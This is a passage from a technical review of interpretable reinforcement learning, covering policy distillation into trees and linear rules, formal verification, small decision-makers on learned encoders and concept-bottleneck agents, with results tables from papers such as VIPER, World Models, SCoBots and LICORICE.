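Visit counts are also a risky guide to a branch's importance. A branch that handles emergencies is rarely visited but may prevent a crash, and VIPER gives extra weight to states of this kind. Ringer and Tokic recognise this problem and set a limit on lost reward to catch it, but this can work only if an emergency occurs in the test runs.

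*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) replaces the single network with many linear rules. Each rule has a reference point, and in any state the agent follows the rule whose reference point is nearest. This divides the states into regions called Voronoi cells. The algorithm starts with one rule and adds more where the existing rule's actions have the lowest value according to the teacher's critic, the network that estimates action values. The teachers were trained with TD3, which learns such a critic. PPO does not, so applying the method to PPO agents would require a substitute for the critic.

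| Task | Teacher's return | Return of the linear rules | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 |

The critic keeps the number of rules down. When Deproost and colleagues placed new reference points at random instead, they needed 152 rules to get a similar return on Lunar Lander.

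One MountainCar policy had only three rules, and Deproost and colleagues could trace the car's whole journey through them, from the first push up the left slope to full power on the right. The BipedalWalker policy had 117 rules. With 24 inputs and four outputs, those rules and their reference points contain roughly 14,500 numbers. A typical PPO network, with the two layers of 64 units that Schulman and colleagues used for simulated robots, would need about 6,000. The policy's reward is also about a quarter lower than its teacher's. Each rule is simple, but to follow one decision, a person would also have to work out which of the 117 reference points is nearest in 24 dimensions. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the borders between cells may be too complex to give any insight.

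### Checking a tree that is too large to read

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER mainly to produce policies with properties a computer could prove. A tree with hundreds of nodes may suit that purpose even if nobody reads it.

They demonstrated this with a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and the tree applies one fixed action in each region of states, so linear formulas describe every possible step. To prove that the agent never loses, it is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. A program called a solver searches for a starting state from which the ball does not return in time. If none exists, the proof is complete.

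The solver found a position and speed of the ball for which the tree would miss. Ordinary tests had not revealed this error, and the tree had earned a perfect reward in them, which is a strong argument for verification. Bastani and colleagues fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer, so the proof applies to the modified game.

A proof of this kind requires exact rules for how the environment changes. Bastani and colleagues did not have these rules for Atari Pong, so they could only verify robustness, meaning that small changes in the input do not change the action.

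Some researchers report that trees are orders of magnitude faster to verify than networks. Kohler and colleagues consider this comparison unreliable because trees and networks need different verification software. They measured only neural networks, using 500 random questions per environment about whether a policy can choose certain actions in certain states. Networks that scored as more readable were much faster to verify. Random questions rarely correspond to real dangers, such as a lander's policy pushing the craft towards the ground when it is already low. Kohler and colleagues say that how to choose questions that cover all risks is an open problem.

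## Does a separately learned representation allow a simple decision-maker?

Trees and short programs work best when someone has already turned the screen into a list of positions and speeds, but many agents receive only images. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux, 2018) uses one program that learns to describe the image and a separate, tiny network that chooses the action. When a single deep network learns both jobs at once, the policy is almost impossible to study on its own. Cuccu and colleagues suspected that the policy is only a small part of such a network, since good play in many Atari games does not look very complex. If so, separating the two jobs should leave a small policy that is perhaps easier for people to understand.

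### A growing dictionary and six neurons

Their encoder reduces each frame to a greyscale image of 70 by 80 pixels and describes it as a sum of images from a dictionary, which is empty at first. It works as follows:

1. Find the dictionary image most similar to the frame and write down a 1 for it.
2. Subtract this image from the frame. Set negative values to zero, because they stand for things that are in the dictionary image but not in the frame.
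3. Repeat with the remainder until little is left or the code contains the maximum number of 1s.
4. If a lot is left over from a training frame, add the remainder to the dictionary as a new image.

The resulting code has one digit per dictionary image, 1 if the encoder used it and 0 if not. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and lights them up, the first dictionary image showed the opening screen. Later ones showed lit cubes, the player's character and an enemy. The subtraction works pixel by pixel, so an enemy that has moved no longer matches its old image. This may be why games with many small moving objects tended to need more than 100 dictionary images, while the average was around 30 to 50.

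The decision-maker is a single layer with one neuron for each possible action, which means 6 neurons in Qbert and 18 in games that use every joystick position. Each neuron adds up the weighted digits of the code, the weighted previous outputs of all the neurons, and a constant. The agent takes the action whose neuron has the highest output. With $n$ dictionary images, the Qbert network has

$$6 \times (n + 6 + 1)$$

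weights, or 222 for 30 images and 342 for 50. Cuccu and colleagues give a figure of about 3,000 for their largest networks, which corresponds to 18 neurons and a code of roughly 150 digits.

An evolutionary algorithm trains the weights without using gradients. It draws many sets of weights from a bell curve, plays the game with each, and shifts the curve towards the sets that scored best. When the dictionary grows, the new connections start with a weight of zero, so the agent's behaviour stays the same until evolution changes those weights.

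The table compares the scores with those of two earlier methods that also evolve networks, HyperNEAT and OpenAI's evolution strategy. For games with 18 actions, HyperNEAT's networks have about 3,034 neurons and the evolution strategy's have about 650.

| Game | Neurons | Dictionary code and tiny network | HyperNEAT | OpenAI's evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 6 | 325 | 3,590 | 1,166.5 |
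| Fishing Derby | 18 | −10 | −49 | −49 |
| Frostbite | 18 | 300 | 2,260 | 370 |
| Kangaroo | 18 | 1,200 | 800 | 11,200 |
| Name This Game | 6 | 920 | 6,742 | 4,503 |
| Phoenix | 8 | 4,600 | 1,762 | 4,041 |
| Qbert | 6 | 1,250 | 695 | 147.5 |
| Seaquest | 18 | 320 | 716 | 1,390 |
| Space Invaders | 6 | 830 | 1,251 | 678.5 |
| Time Pilot | 10 | 4,600 | 7,340 | 4,970 |

Cuccu and colleagues call these results comparable, which is generous given that the tiny networks beat both competing methods in three games and lost to both in five. But each game ended after only 200 actions, and training took only two to three hours on one machine. The comparison also leaves out PPO and DQN. The results are still good evidence that some Atari games need only a small decision-maker. The 2021 journal version, *Playing Atari with few neurons*, draws the same conclusion about both control and image processing.

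Cuccu and colleagues measured scores and sizes but did not try to explain any decisions, so the hope that people would find the policy easier to understand remained untested. One advantage of their code for a reader is that every digit refers to an image that someone can look at. If ten images are in use, the output of a neuron in the Qbert network depends on ten weights for those images, six for the previous outputs and one constant.

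### A linear layer on a world model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, put an even simpler decision-maker on top of a much larger encoder. In CarRacing, their first task, the agent sees a car from above and has to cover a randomly generated track quickly. They trained the agent's three parts one after the other:

1. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each frame into 32 numbers, $z_t$, from which it can redraw the frame approximately.
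2. A recurrent network predicts the next frame's 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and its own memory, $h_t$.
3. A controller computes the steering, acceleration and braking with a single linear layer, $a_t = W[z_t\; h_t] + b$.

The VAE and the recurrent network learned from 10,000 episodes of random driving, without the reward. Only the controller learned from the reward. It has 867 parameters, compared with about 4.8 million in the other two parts combined. Each of its three outputs uses 32 weights for the frame, 256 for the memory and one constant.

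The agent averaged 906 over 100 tracks, just above the 900 required to solve the task. According to Ha and Schmidhuber, no earlier method had solved it. Without the memory, a linear controller scored only 632 and left the track on sharper corners. Adding a hidden layer to this controller raised its score to 788. The memory contains information about what is likely to happen next, which the controller would otherwise have to infer from a single frame. Whether a linear rule is enough therefore depends on how much information the encoder has already extracted.

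The second task was Take Cover, a scenario in the shooter game Doom in which the agent must dodge fireballs for as long as possible. Here the controller had 1,088 parameters and trained entirely inside a simulation generated by the recurrent network. Its best version survived an average of 1,092 steps in the real game, above the required 750.

In early experiments, however, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, which does not work in the real game. When the simulation had almost no randomness, the controller survived 2,086 steps in it but only 193 in the real game, fewer than a random policy's 210. The problem is immediately clear from these two scores, but it would not be from the controller's 1,088 weights, which apply to unnamed numbers.

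Later research has simplified the decision-maker further and also combined parts of the learned representation. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019), a linear policy for CarRacing received only the ten hidden units of a small learned model, so it needed only 30 weights, plus perhaps a constant for each of the three outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the later Dreamer agents merged the image encoder and the memory into one jointly trained model.

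### Ten patches out of 529

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) tried to make the encoder small as well. Their agent cuts each frame into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels. For each patch, self-attention divides a total weight of 1 among all the patches, based on their contents. The agent keeps the ten patches that receive the most weight overall and passes only their positions, 20 numbers, to an LSTM with 16 units, which chooses the action.

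The whole agent has 3,667 parameters, compared with 445,955 for the PPO agent that Tang and colleagues used as a baseline. It scored 914 in CarRacing, where PPO scored 865, and 1,125 in Take Cover. The next table shows where each agent's parameters are. The figure for the dictionary is the number of stored pixel values, assuming 30 to 50 images.

| Agent and task | Encoder | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
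| Dictionary code, Qbert | 168,000–280,000 | 222–342 |
| VAE and memory, CarRacing | 4,770,915 | 867 |
| VAE and memory, Take Cover | 6,125,700 | 1,088 |
| Patch selection, CarRacing | 1,184 | 2,483 |

In the first three rows, almost all the numbers are in the encoder. In the last, most are in the decision-maker.

Showing the chosen patches gives a partly faithful explanation by design, because the LSTM receives nothing else from the frame. In CarRacing, the patches mostly lay on the edge of the road and moved to the bends before the car turned. In Take Cover, they covered fireballs, but also the portrait of the player's character at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that the agent used the portrait as a fixed point for judging distances, which is plausible but untested. The patches show what information the LSTM had, but not how it used it. Someone who sees a patch on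 a fireball may also forget that the LSTM received only the patch's position and no direct information about its contents.

The agent coped well with some of the irrelevant changes that Tang and colleagues made to the scene without retraining it. With black bars at the sides of the CarRacing screen, it scored 900, while PPO fell from 865 to 615 and the World Models agent from 901 to 166. But when they added a fake lane next to the road, the agent drove on that instead. When they trained it from scratch with random noise as the background, it chose only patches of noise, yet still scored 577. This casts doubt on the idea that the chosen patches show what matters for the task.

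### Rotating the representation

Saulières calls a policy inherently understandable if people can explain each decision by looking at the policy's form, such as an equation. The controller in *World Models* is an equation with 289 parameters for each output. A patient person could work through it, which makes it simulatable in Lipton's terms, but it is not decomposable because its inputs have no names.

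Giving the numbers names afterwards may not help, because the choice of coordinates can be arbitrary. Suppose a Pong agent's encoder computes two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the agent moves up if $z_1$ is greater than zero. The weights are then (1, 0). Now rotate the representation by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Since $z_1 = 0.71u_1 + 0.71u_2$, the same rule now has the weights (0.71, 0.71). The agent takes the same action in every state. The first version suggests that only one coordinate matters, and the second that both matter equally. The same is true for any number of coordinates, because rotating both the weights $w$ and the representation $z$ leaves the score unchanged:

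$$(Rw) \cdot (Rz) = w \cdot z$$

If the encoder ends in a linear layer, the rotation can be part of that layer's weights and needs no extra computation. An observer could not tell from the agent's behaviour whether it used the rotated version.

Attributions change along with the weights. In a state where $z = (2, 1)$, the score is 2. If both coordinates average zero, SHAP with independent replacement gives them contributions of 2 and 0. After the rotation, the same state is represented as about (0.71, 2.12), the score is still 2, and the contributions are 0.5 and 1.5. A decision tree changes even more, since it now needs many splits where one on $z_1$ was enough.

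A named input such as vertical speed means the same thing to every reader. In one of the linear rules that Qian and colleagues derived for Lunar Lander, the score for firing the main engine includes −66.1 times the vertical speed, so the score rises as the craft falls faster. The weights can still mislead if the inputs are correlated. Small networks can also work with named inputs. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle pruned a Pong policy, trained using PPO on six named inputs, to 37 parameters without lowering its perfect average score of 21.

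### What could fix the coordinates

A weight has a stable meaning only if something in the training favours one set of coordinates over the others. The VAE's training does this only weakly. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), another version of *World Models*, explains that the training pushes the 32 numbers towards a bell curve. A standard bell curve in 32 dimensions looks the same from every direction, so it doesn't favour any particular axes. Other details of the training may favour some axes, but not on the basis of whether people can name what they represent.

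One option is to tie the axes to the agent's actions. François-Lavet, Precup and colleagues (2018), in *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations*, trained an encoder to compress an image into two or three numbers that predict what each action will change. In a small maze without rewards, 5,000 random moves were enough for it to produce a sensible two-dimensional map. They could then add a term to the training objective:

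$$\mathcal{L} = -\cos\big(\tau(x,a),\, v(a)\big)$$

Here $\tau(x,a)$ is the predicted change in the representation $x$ after action $a$, and $v(a)$ is a direction the researchers choose. The term is smallest when $\tau(x,a)$ and $v(a)$ point the same way. Setting $v = (1, 0)$ for one move made that move increase the first coordinate. In Catcher, where a paddle catches falling blocks, the researchers made the first coordinate rise or fall with the paddle's movements and the second increase with time.

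This directly addresses the rotation problem, but the researcher has to know in advance what the axes should stand for. It works most naturally for things the agent controls. François-Lavet and colleagues also judged readability from plots. Their decision-maker combined a multi-layer network with planning, so the experiment does not show that readable coordinates allow a simple policy.

In *Decoupling feature extraction from policy learning*, Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2019) measured how well learned coordinates matched real ones. They trained PPO agents to steer robots to a target using 200-number representations learned from camera images. In their preferred encoder, two of the numbers were trained to predict the action the robot had just taken, which made them more likely to track its position. The other 198 were trained to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. The table gives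 results for a simulated wheeled robot. A correlation of 1 means a learned coordinate matches the true one perfectly.

| Representation | Robot position, x and y | Target position, x and y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 243.7 |
| Learned from true positions | 0.69, 0.73 | 0.60, 0.61 | 243.9 |
| Divided into two groups | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.61, 0.73 | 237.8 |
| Autoencoder | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.20, 0.25 | 230.3 |
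| Same goals, not divided | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.22, 0.20 | 216.8 |
| Untrained random network | 0.59, 0.54 | 0.50, 0.42 | 201.5 |

Reward is a poor guide to readability here. The autoencoder's coordinates correlated less with the true positions than an untrained network's did, but PPO earned more reward with them. When Raffin and colleagues varied one of the autoencoder's coordinates, both the robot and the target moved in the reconstructed image, so a low correlation does not mean that the information is missing. In the rotated Pong example, if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and have equal variance, each new coordinate has a correlation of only 0.71 with $z_1$, although the two together determine it exactly.

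Even the encoder that learned from the true positions reached only moderate correlations, probably because the labels applied to predictions made from the 200 numbers, not to the numbers themselves. Supervision can determine what a coordinate means only if it applies to that coordinate, as in a concept bottleneck.

Sparsity fixes the axes of a learned representation without labels. Suppose two features never occur together, so the possible codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). After a rotation by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each code now has two non-zero numbers whose absolute values add up to 1.41 instead of 1. Penalising this sum during training therefore favours the original axes. The dictionary code of Cuccu and colleagues constrains the representation even more, because its digits can only be 0 or 1.

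Recent work applies this idea to networks that are already trained. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) studies vision-language-action models (VLAs), which control robots using camera images and written instructions. Such a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several. A sparse autoencoder converts the layer's values into a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero at any moment. Each feature is meant to track one quantity. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses 2,048 features, at most 64 of them active at once, to look for patterns associated with success or failure.

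Sparse features still need a test of what they mean. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores them against concepts defined by people, such as the shape of the object the agent selects. The measure is precision:

$$\text{Prec}(j,c) = P(c = 1 \mid z_j > 0)$$

If feature $j$ is active in 50 decisions and the agent selects a square in 45 of them, its precision for "square" is 0.9. This tests the explanation rather than the score but, like a successful probe, high precision does not prove that the agent uses the feature. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares features with events in recordings of the robot's behaviour, and warns against assuming that a policy's representation consists of clean concepts. All four works examine what a trained policy represents internally, so they do not show whether a small decision-maker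 on top of sparse features would be easier to explain.

The coordinates of an image patch also have a clear meaning, because they give a position on the screen. But the agent of Tang and colleagues orders its inputs by the number of votes each patch receives. The third-ranked patch might show the edge of the road in one frame and a bend in the next, so a weight on its position has no constant meaning either.

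### Locating the difficulty in the encoder

In the extreme case, the encoder could make the decision itself and output a single number that is positive for "up" and negative for "down". The decision-maker would then have only one weight, but the entire policy would be hidden in the encoder. A small decision-maker is therefore informative only if the encoder is limited in what it can do.

Training a representation without rewards limits how much it can contribute to the decision. In CarRacing, the VAE and the recurrent network never received the reward, so whatever makes the agent prefer the road to the grass must be in the controller's 867 parameters. Cuccu and colleagues similarly argue that their encoder's operations are too basic to contribute much to the decision. But the encoder still determines what the decision-maker can respond to. If an enemy covers only a few pixels, the encoder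 may stop before it has accounted for them, and two frames that call for different actions then get the same code. The limit is much weaker for the agent of Tang and colleagues, who evolved the choice of patches and the LSTM together to maximise the score, so choosing the patches is already part of the decision.

Where the encoder is limited in this way, a small decision-maker makes faults easier to trace. With a linear layer, an engineer can calculate exactly how much each coordinate contributed to an action, without SHAP or a surrogate. With a VAE, they can also redraw the frame from the code and see what is missing. For example, Ha and Schmidhuber found that the redrawn frames from Take Cover did not always show the right number of monsters.

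The black bars in CarRacing are another example. The bars did not cover anything important, and the controller applied the same linear rule, so the drop in score from 901 to 166 must come from changes in the numbers it received. Tang and colleagues suggest that the VAE had learned to encode details that help redraw the image but are irrelevant to driving. An engineer would therefore know to look for the fault in the encoder, but would still have to work out what its numbers represent.

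## Can the representation be made of concepts people recognise?

A concept bottleneck is an encoder layer in which each unit stands for a named concept chosen before training, such as "the door is open" or "height of the ball". All the information the decision-maker receives passes through this layer. Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 for image classification, where a model might first predict the colour of a bird's wing and then use that to identify the species.

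### Training and correcting named units

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, write the policy of such an agent as

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

The concept predictor $g$ turns the state, here an image, into concept values, and the decision-maker $f$ turns these values into an action. This is the usual split between representation and decision-maker, except that people specify what the representation should contain.

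Rewards alone would not make the units match their names, so training also needs observations labelled with the correct concept values. The simplest approach is to train both parts together on a combined loss:

$$L(\theta) = L^{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda_C\, L^{C}(\theta)$$

For a PPO agent, $L^{\text{RL}}$ is essentially the clipped objective with a minus sign, because training minimises a loss. $L^{C}$ measures the concept error. For a quantity such as a position, this is the squared difference from the true value. For a category, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label. If the door is open and the predictor gives "open" a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.11. With a probability of 0.1, it is 2.30. The weight $\lambda_C$ sets how much concept errors count relative to reward. If it is zero, the network trains like an ordinary one, and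 its units need not match the concepts they are named after.

People can correct such an agent's concepts by hand after it is trained. Ye and colleagues demonstrated this in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In their examples, the agent chose a wrong action because it had the wrong value for one concept, whether the door was open or closed. When they changed only that value and ran $f$ again, the agent chose the right action.

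They also tested corrections on a larger scale. They randomly changed each concept value with a probability of 0.2, or added random noise if the concept was a continuous quantity, which greatly reduced the reward. Restoring the true values one concept at a time raised the reward again. However, they restored the most helpful concepts first, having measured the improvement from each correction. Someone supervising an agent would not know this order in advance.

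A correction of this kind is an intervention, like changing the Sokoban agents' plans, so it is good evidence that the decision-maker uses the unit. It doesn't test whether the concept predictor computes the concept the unit is named after.

### SCoBots: from objects to relations to actions

In many games, the right move depends on how objects relate to each other, such as whether the ball is above the paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore put two concept layers in a row. Their SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents) work as follows:

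1. An object extractor lists the objects in the most recent frames, with their type, current and previous positions, size, colour and orientation.
2. A relation extractor applies fixed formulas to this list to compute quantities such as the distance between two objects along each axis, or an object's speed.
3. PPO trains a small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, to choose an action from these concepts.
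4. VIPER distils the network into a decision tree, which then plays the game.

Only the third step uses reinforcement learning. The formulas in the second step never change, so "distance" means the same thing before and after training.

In Skiing, where the player must pass between pairs of flags, one decision path ends in "right" because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Anyone who knows the game can check whether this reason makes sense. Delfosse and colleagues found that their Pong agent relied on a shortcut by reading such a path.

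Named concepts also let people guide the training. They can remove concepts that have nothing to do with the task, such as the colours in Pong, as well as redundant actions. Pong accepts commands for "fire", "left" and "right", but all three have the same effect as doing nothing. People can also define additional rewards in terms of the concepts:

$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, g_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the value of a relation, such as the distance to the ball, and $\alpha_k$ is a positive or negative weight that a person chooses. A negative weight on this distance encourages the agent to keep the paddle close to the ball.

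### Nine Atari games

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and ordinary pixel agents with PPO on nine Atari games. Each agent trained for 20 million frames, and the scores are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Game | SCoBots, no guidance | SCoBots, guided | Pixel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
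| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

They conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as pixel agents in all nine games. This is broadly right, although the guided version did clearly worse in Boxing. The guided agents also received additional rewards in Kangaroo and Skiing that the pixel agents did not. Without guidance, SCoBots did as badly in Skiing as the pixel agents, and both did worse than a random policy, which scores −17,098.

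The pixel agents also scored well below their best. They played the current version of the games, which repeats the previous action at random a quarter of the time. On an older version without this feature, they scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. The table therefore shows that using named concepts reduced performance only slightly under these conditions, but not that SCoBots would match the best pixel agents.

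Two further experiments tested the concept layers. In the first, the researchers made the object extractor miss objects 5 per cent of the time and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of three pixels along each axis. The agents learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. These agents were the neural networks from the third step, so the result doesn't show how well the distilled trees cope with noise. A tree might do worse, because an error of a few pixels can push a value across a threshold.

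The second experiment removed the relations between objects and kept only each object's own properties. The networks performed noticeably worse in one game, Seaquest, but the trees performed worse in six. A network can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, but a tree needs that distance supplied as an input, as in INTERPRETER. A small, readable decision-maker therefore depends more on well-chosen concepts than a network does.

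### What happens when the objects come from pixels?

In all these experiments, the object extractor used OCAtari, a program that reads object positions from the emulator's memory instead of the screen. This also shortened training, which took 7.5 hours on average for SCoBots and 10.8 for the pixel agents. A robot or a car has no such memory to read, so the experiments did not test the hardest part of the problem, which is finding the objects in images.

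In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) replaced OCAtari with an extractor that learns from images without labelled objects. A network learns to redraw each frame as a background plus separate foreground objects, using information about motion to help locate them. A clustering algorithm then sorts the objects into types, and a tracker links each object to its position in the previous frame. PPO trains a second network on the resulting concepts, and the ECLAIRE algorithm converts this second network into if-then rules.

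The table shows average scores for the configuration with the best final rule set in each game. The maximum is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

| Source of the objects | Decision-maker | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator's memory | Network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Emulator's memory | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned from pixels | Network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Learned from pixels | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
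| None (pixel agent) | Network | 16.4 | 90.3 |

The learned extractor does little harm to scores in Pong, but in Boxing it lowers the network's score by 28 points and the rules' score by 39. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one step to the next. The Pong result also depended on a person first removing unnecessary concepts. When all concepts remained, the rules lost by an average of 7.6 points. Each figure is an average of only five games.

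In Skiing, the extractor identified about four out of five objects correctly, but it labelled many trees as the player. An explanation based on these incorrect labels would be readable but wrong. For example, a decision path might show the skier turning right because of the distance between the player and the flag, when the object labelled as the player was a tree.

The rules were also hard to read. According to Grandien and colleagues, there were too many of them, they had long lists of conditions, and rules with different actions could apply to the same state. A majority vote then decided the action. Using named concepts therefore did not make this decision-maker simulatable in Lipton's sense.

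### Who labels the concepts?

If concepts cannot be read from memory or found automatically, someone has to label examples. With the combined loss, training needs a label for every state the agent encounters. In the five tasks that Ye and colleagues studied, this came to between one and 15 million labels. Their method, LICORICE, needed at most 5,000. It repeats four steps:

1. The current agent plays, and the algorithm keeps a random selection of states, because consecutive images are almost identical and labelling them all would be wasteful.
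2. Several concept predictors, trained on the labels collected so far, predict the concepts in these states.
3. The algorithm requests labels for the states on which the predictors disagree most.
4. The main concept predictor learns from all the labels. The algorithm then freezes it and trains the decision-maker with PPO.

For a concept with distinct categories, the disagreement among $N$ predictors is

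$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_{c} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[g_i(s) = c]$$

The sum counts how many predictors chose category $c$. If three of five predict "open" and two predict "closed", the disagreement is 0.4. If all five agree, it is 0, and a label would probably do little to improve them.

The repetition matters because an untrained agent visits different states from a skilled one. In DoorKey, an agent that moves at random rarely gets through the door, so its images show little of what is behind the door. When Ye and colleagues used only one round in a version of CartPole played from images, the reward fell from 100 to 53 per cent of what PPO achieved with the true concept values.

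The full version of LICORICE achieved close to 100 per cent of that reward in every task. It used 300 labels in each of two grid worlds, 500 in CartPole, 3,000 in Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. However, the labels came from the simulators, as a substitute for people who make no mistakes. Some concepts in Pong have hundreds of possible values, so a person would have to measure positions to the pixel and estimate speeds from several frames.

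Ye and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o, a 2024 model that processes text and images, to label the concepts. The agents then achieved 83 per cent of the maximum reward in DoorKey and 88 per cent in the other grid world, but less than 25 per cent in the remaining three tasks. In DoorKey, the trained predictor got 31 per cent of the concept values wrong, almost the same error rate as GPT-4o's labels. An agent can evidently earn a fairly high reward even when nearly a third of the concept values it displays are wrong.

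### Letting a model name the concepts

In LICORICE, people still decide which concepts the agent should have. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces iTRACE, which leaves this decision to a model as well. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, receives a short description of the task and some sample images, and lists the quantities that matter. For Skiing, it listed the positions of the skier, the next gate and the closest tree, and the skier's horizontal speed.

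A second model wrote a program to extract these quantities from an image that other software had divided into segments. The researchers requested 50 programs, discarded those that crashed or always returned the same values, and kept the one whose output was most common among the rest. This program was too slow for reinforcement learning, so they trained a small network on 7,000 images to reproduce its output about 20,000 times faster. They then used PPO to train a decision tree with a simple linear rule at each endpoint.

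In Skiing, a grid world and a highway simulator, the tree scored close to a pixel network and better than a neural network with the same named inputs. The small network reproduced most of the extracted values accurately, but the researchers measured its accuracy against the generated program's output, so any mistake in the program would count as correct. They did not test interpretability directly, relying instead on performance as a substitute and on an earlier user study of similar trees.

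### Which concepts does a decision need?

A long list of named concepts is no easier to use than a long list of weights. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) proposes an automatic way to choose a few concepts from a list of candidates. The paper calls a concept decision-relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that require different actions.

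To make this exact, they first define the distance between two states as the largest difference between their action values:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_{a} |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|$$

The abstraction error of a concept set is the largest distance between any two states that have the same concept values:

$$\epsilon(g) = \max_{s,s':\, g(s)=g(s')} D_{s,s'}$$

An error of zero means that the concepts merge only states in which every action is worth the same. For a set of concepts $c$, the best policy that uses only these concepts loses at most the following amount compared with the best possible policy:

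$$V^{*}(s) - V^{*}_{c}(s) \le \frac{2\,\epsilon(g_c)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One example has four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can stay or move to a neighbouring state, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3. The best policy is to stay in states 1 and 3 and to move from states 2 and 4. The concept "the number is even" separates these two pairs, so its abstraction error is zero and the agent loses no return. The concept "the number is divisible by 3" separates only state 3 from the rest. An agent with this concept has to take the same action in states 1, 2 and 4, so it leaves state 1 when it should stay, and the average return falls from 9.5 to 9.1.

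The example also shows how loose the bound is. With a discount factor of 0.9, which fits these returns, the second concept has an abstraction error of 1.9, because staying is worth 10 in state 1 but only 8.1 in state 2. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380, while the actual loss is at most 0.9 and no policy can earn more than 10. At the more common discount factor of 0.99, the error is multiplied by 20,000. The bound supports the idea that a low abstraction error is good, but it rarely gives a useful guarantee for a particular agent. Raman and colleagues note that the term $(1-\gamma)^2$ is standard in this area and that a tighter bound would be hard to obtain.

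Their algorithm selects at most $k$ concepts so that the states these concepts fail to separate are as close together as possible. Like VIPER, it needs estimates of the action values. People or language models have to supply the candidate concepts, which are all yes-or-no, such as whether the ball's speed is below a threshold.

When the algorithm could keep a quarter of the candidate concepts and their values were always correct, it beat random selection and two simple rules in four of five tasks. Its reward in CartPole was 159 per cent higher than the best alternative's, but its advantage in Boxing was only 5 per cent, and it did poorly in Pong. When networks predicted the concepts from images, the algorithm did at least as well as the alternatives in all four tasks tested. Well-chosen concepts also made corrections more effective. After Raman and colleagues corrected a random half of the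 concepts, the algorithm's agents still had the highest reward in all four tasks, although the advantage in Boxing was only 0.5 per cent.

A quarter of the candidates can still be a lot. In Pong, the agent uses 57 of 228. Most are thresholds on a few positions and speeds, so a reader has to combine several yes-or-no answers to work out where the ball is.

### Concepts for a robot in a kitchen

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a concept bottleneck to a real robot that stores food, heats bread, prepares a cola and brews coffee. At each stage, a decision tree chooses a skill, such as closing the microwave, and a separate controller moves the arm. A language model proposed the concepts, such as "bread inside microwave", and the researchers reviewed them by hand. A vision-language model then labelled each training image with a yes or no for every concept. The robot needs neither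 model after training.

ConceptTree uses imitation learning, so it learns from an expert's choice of skills rather than from rewards. It is relevant here because it applies the same combination of concept layer and tree outside games. Wen and colleagues measured how much of each task the agent completed before it first chose a wrong skill. In the results below, every method also received information from the previous step.

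| Decision-maker | Store food | Heat bread | Cola | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree over concepts | 94.9% | 84.6% | 95.1% | 37.1% |
| Linear rule over the same concepts | 100% | 79.7% | 87.3% | 18.2% |
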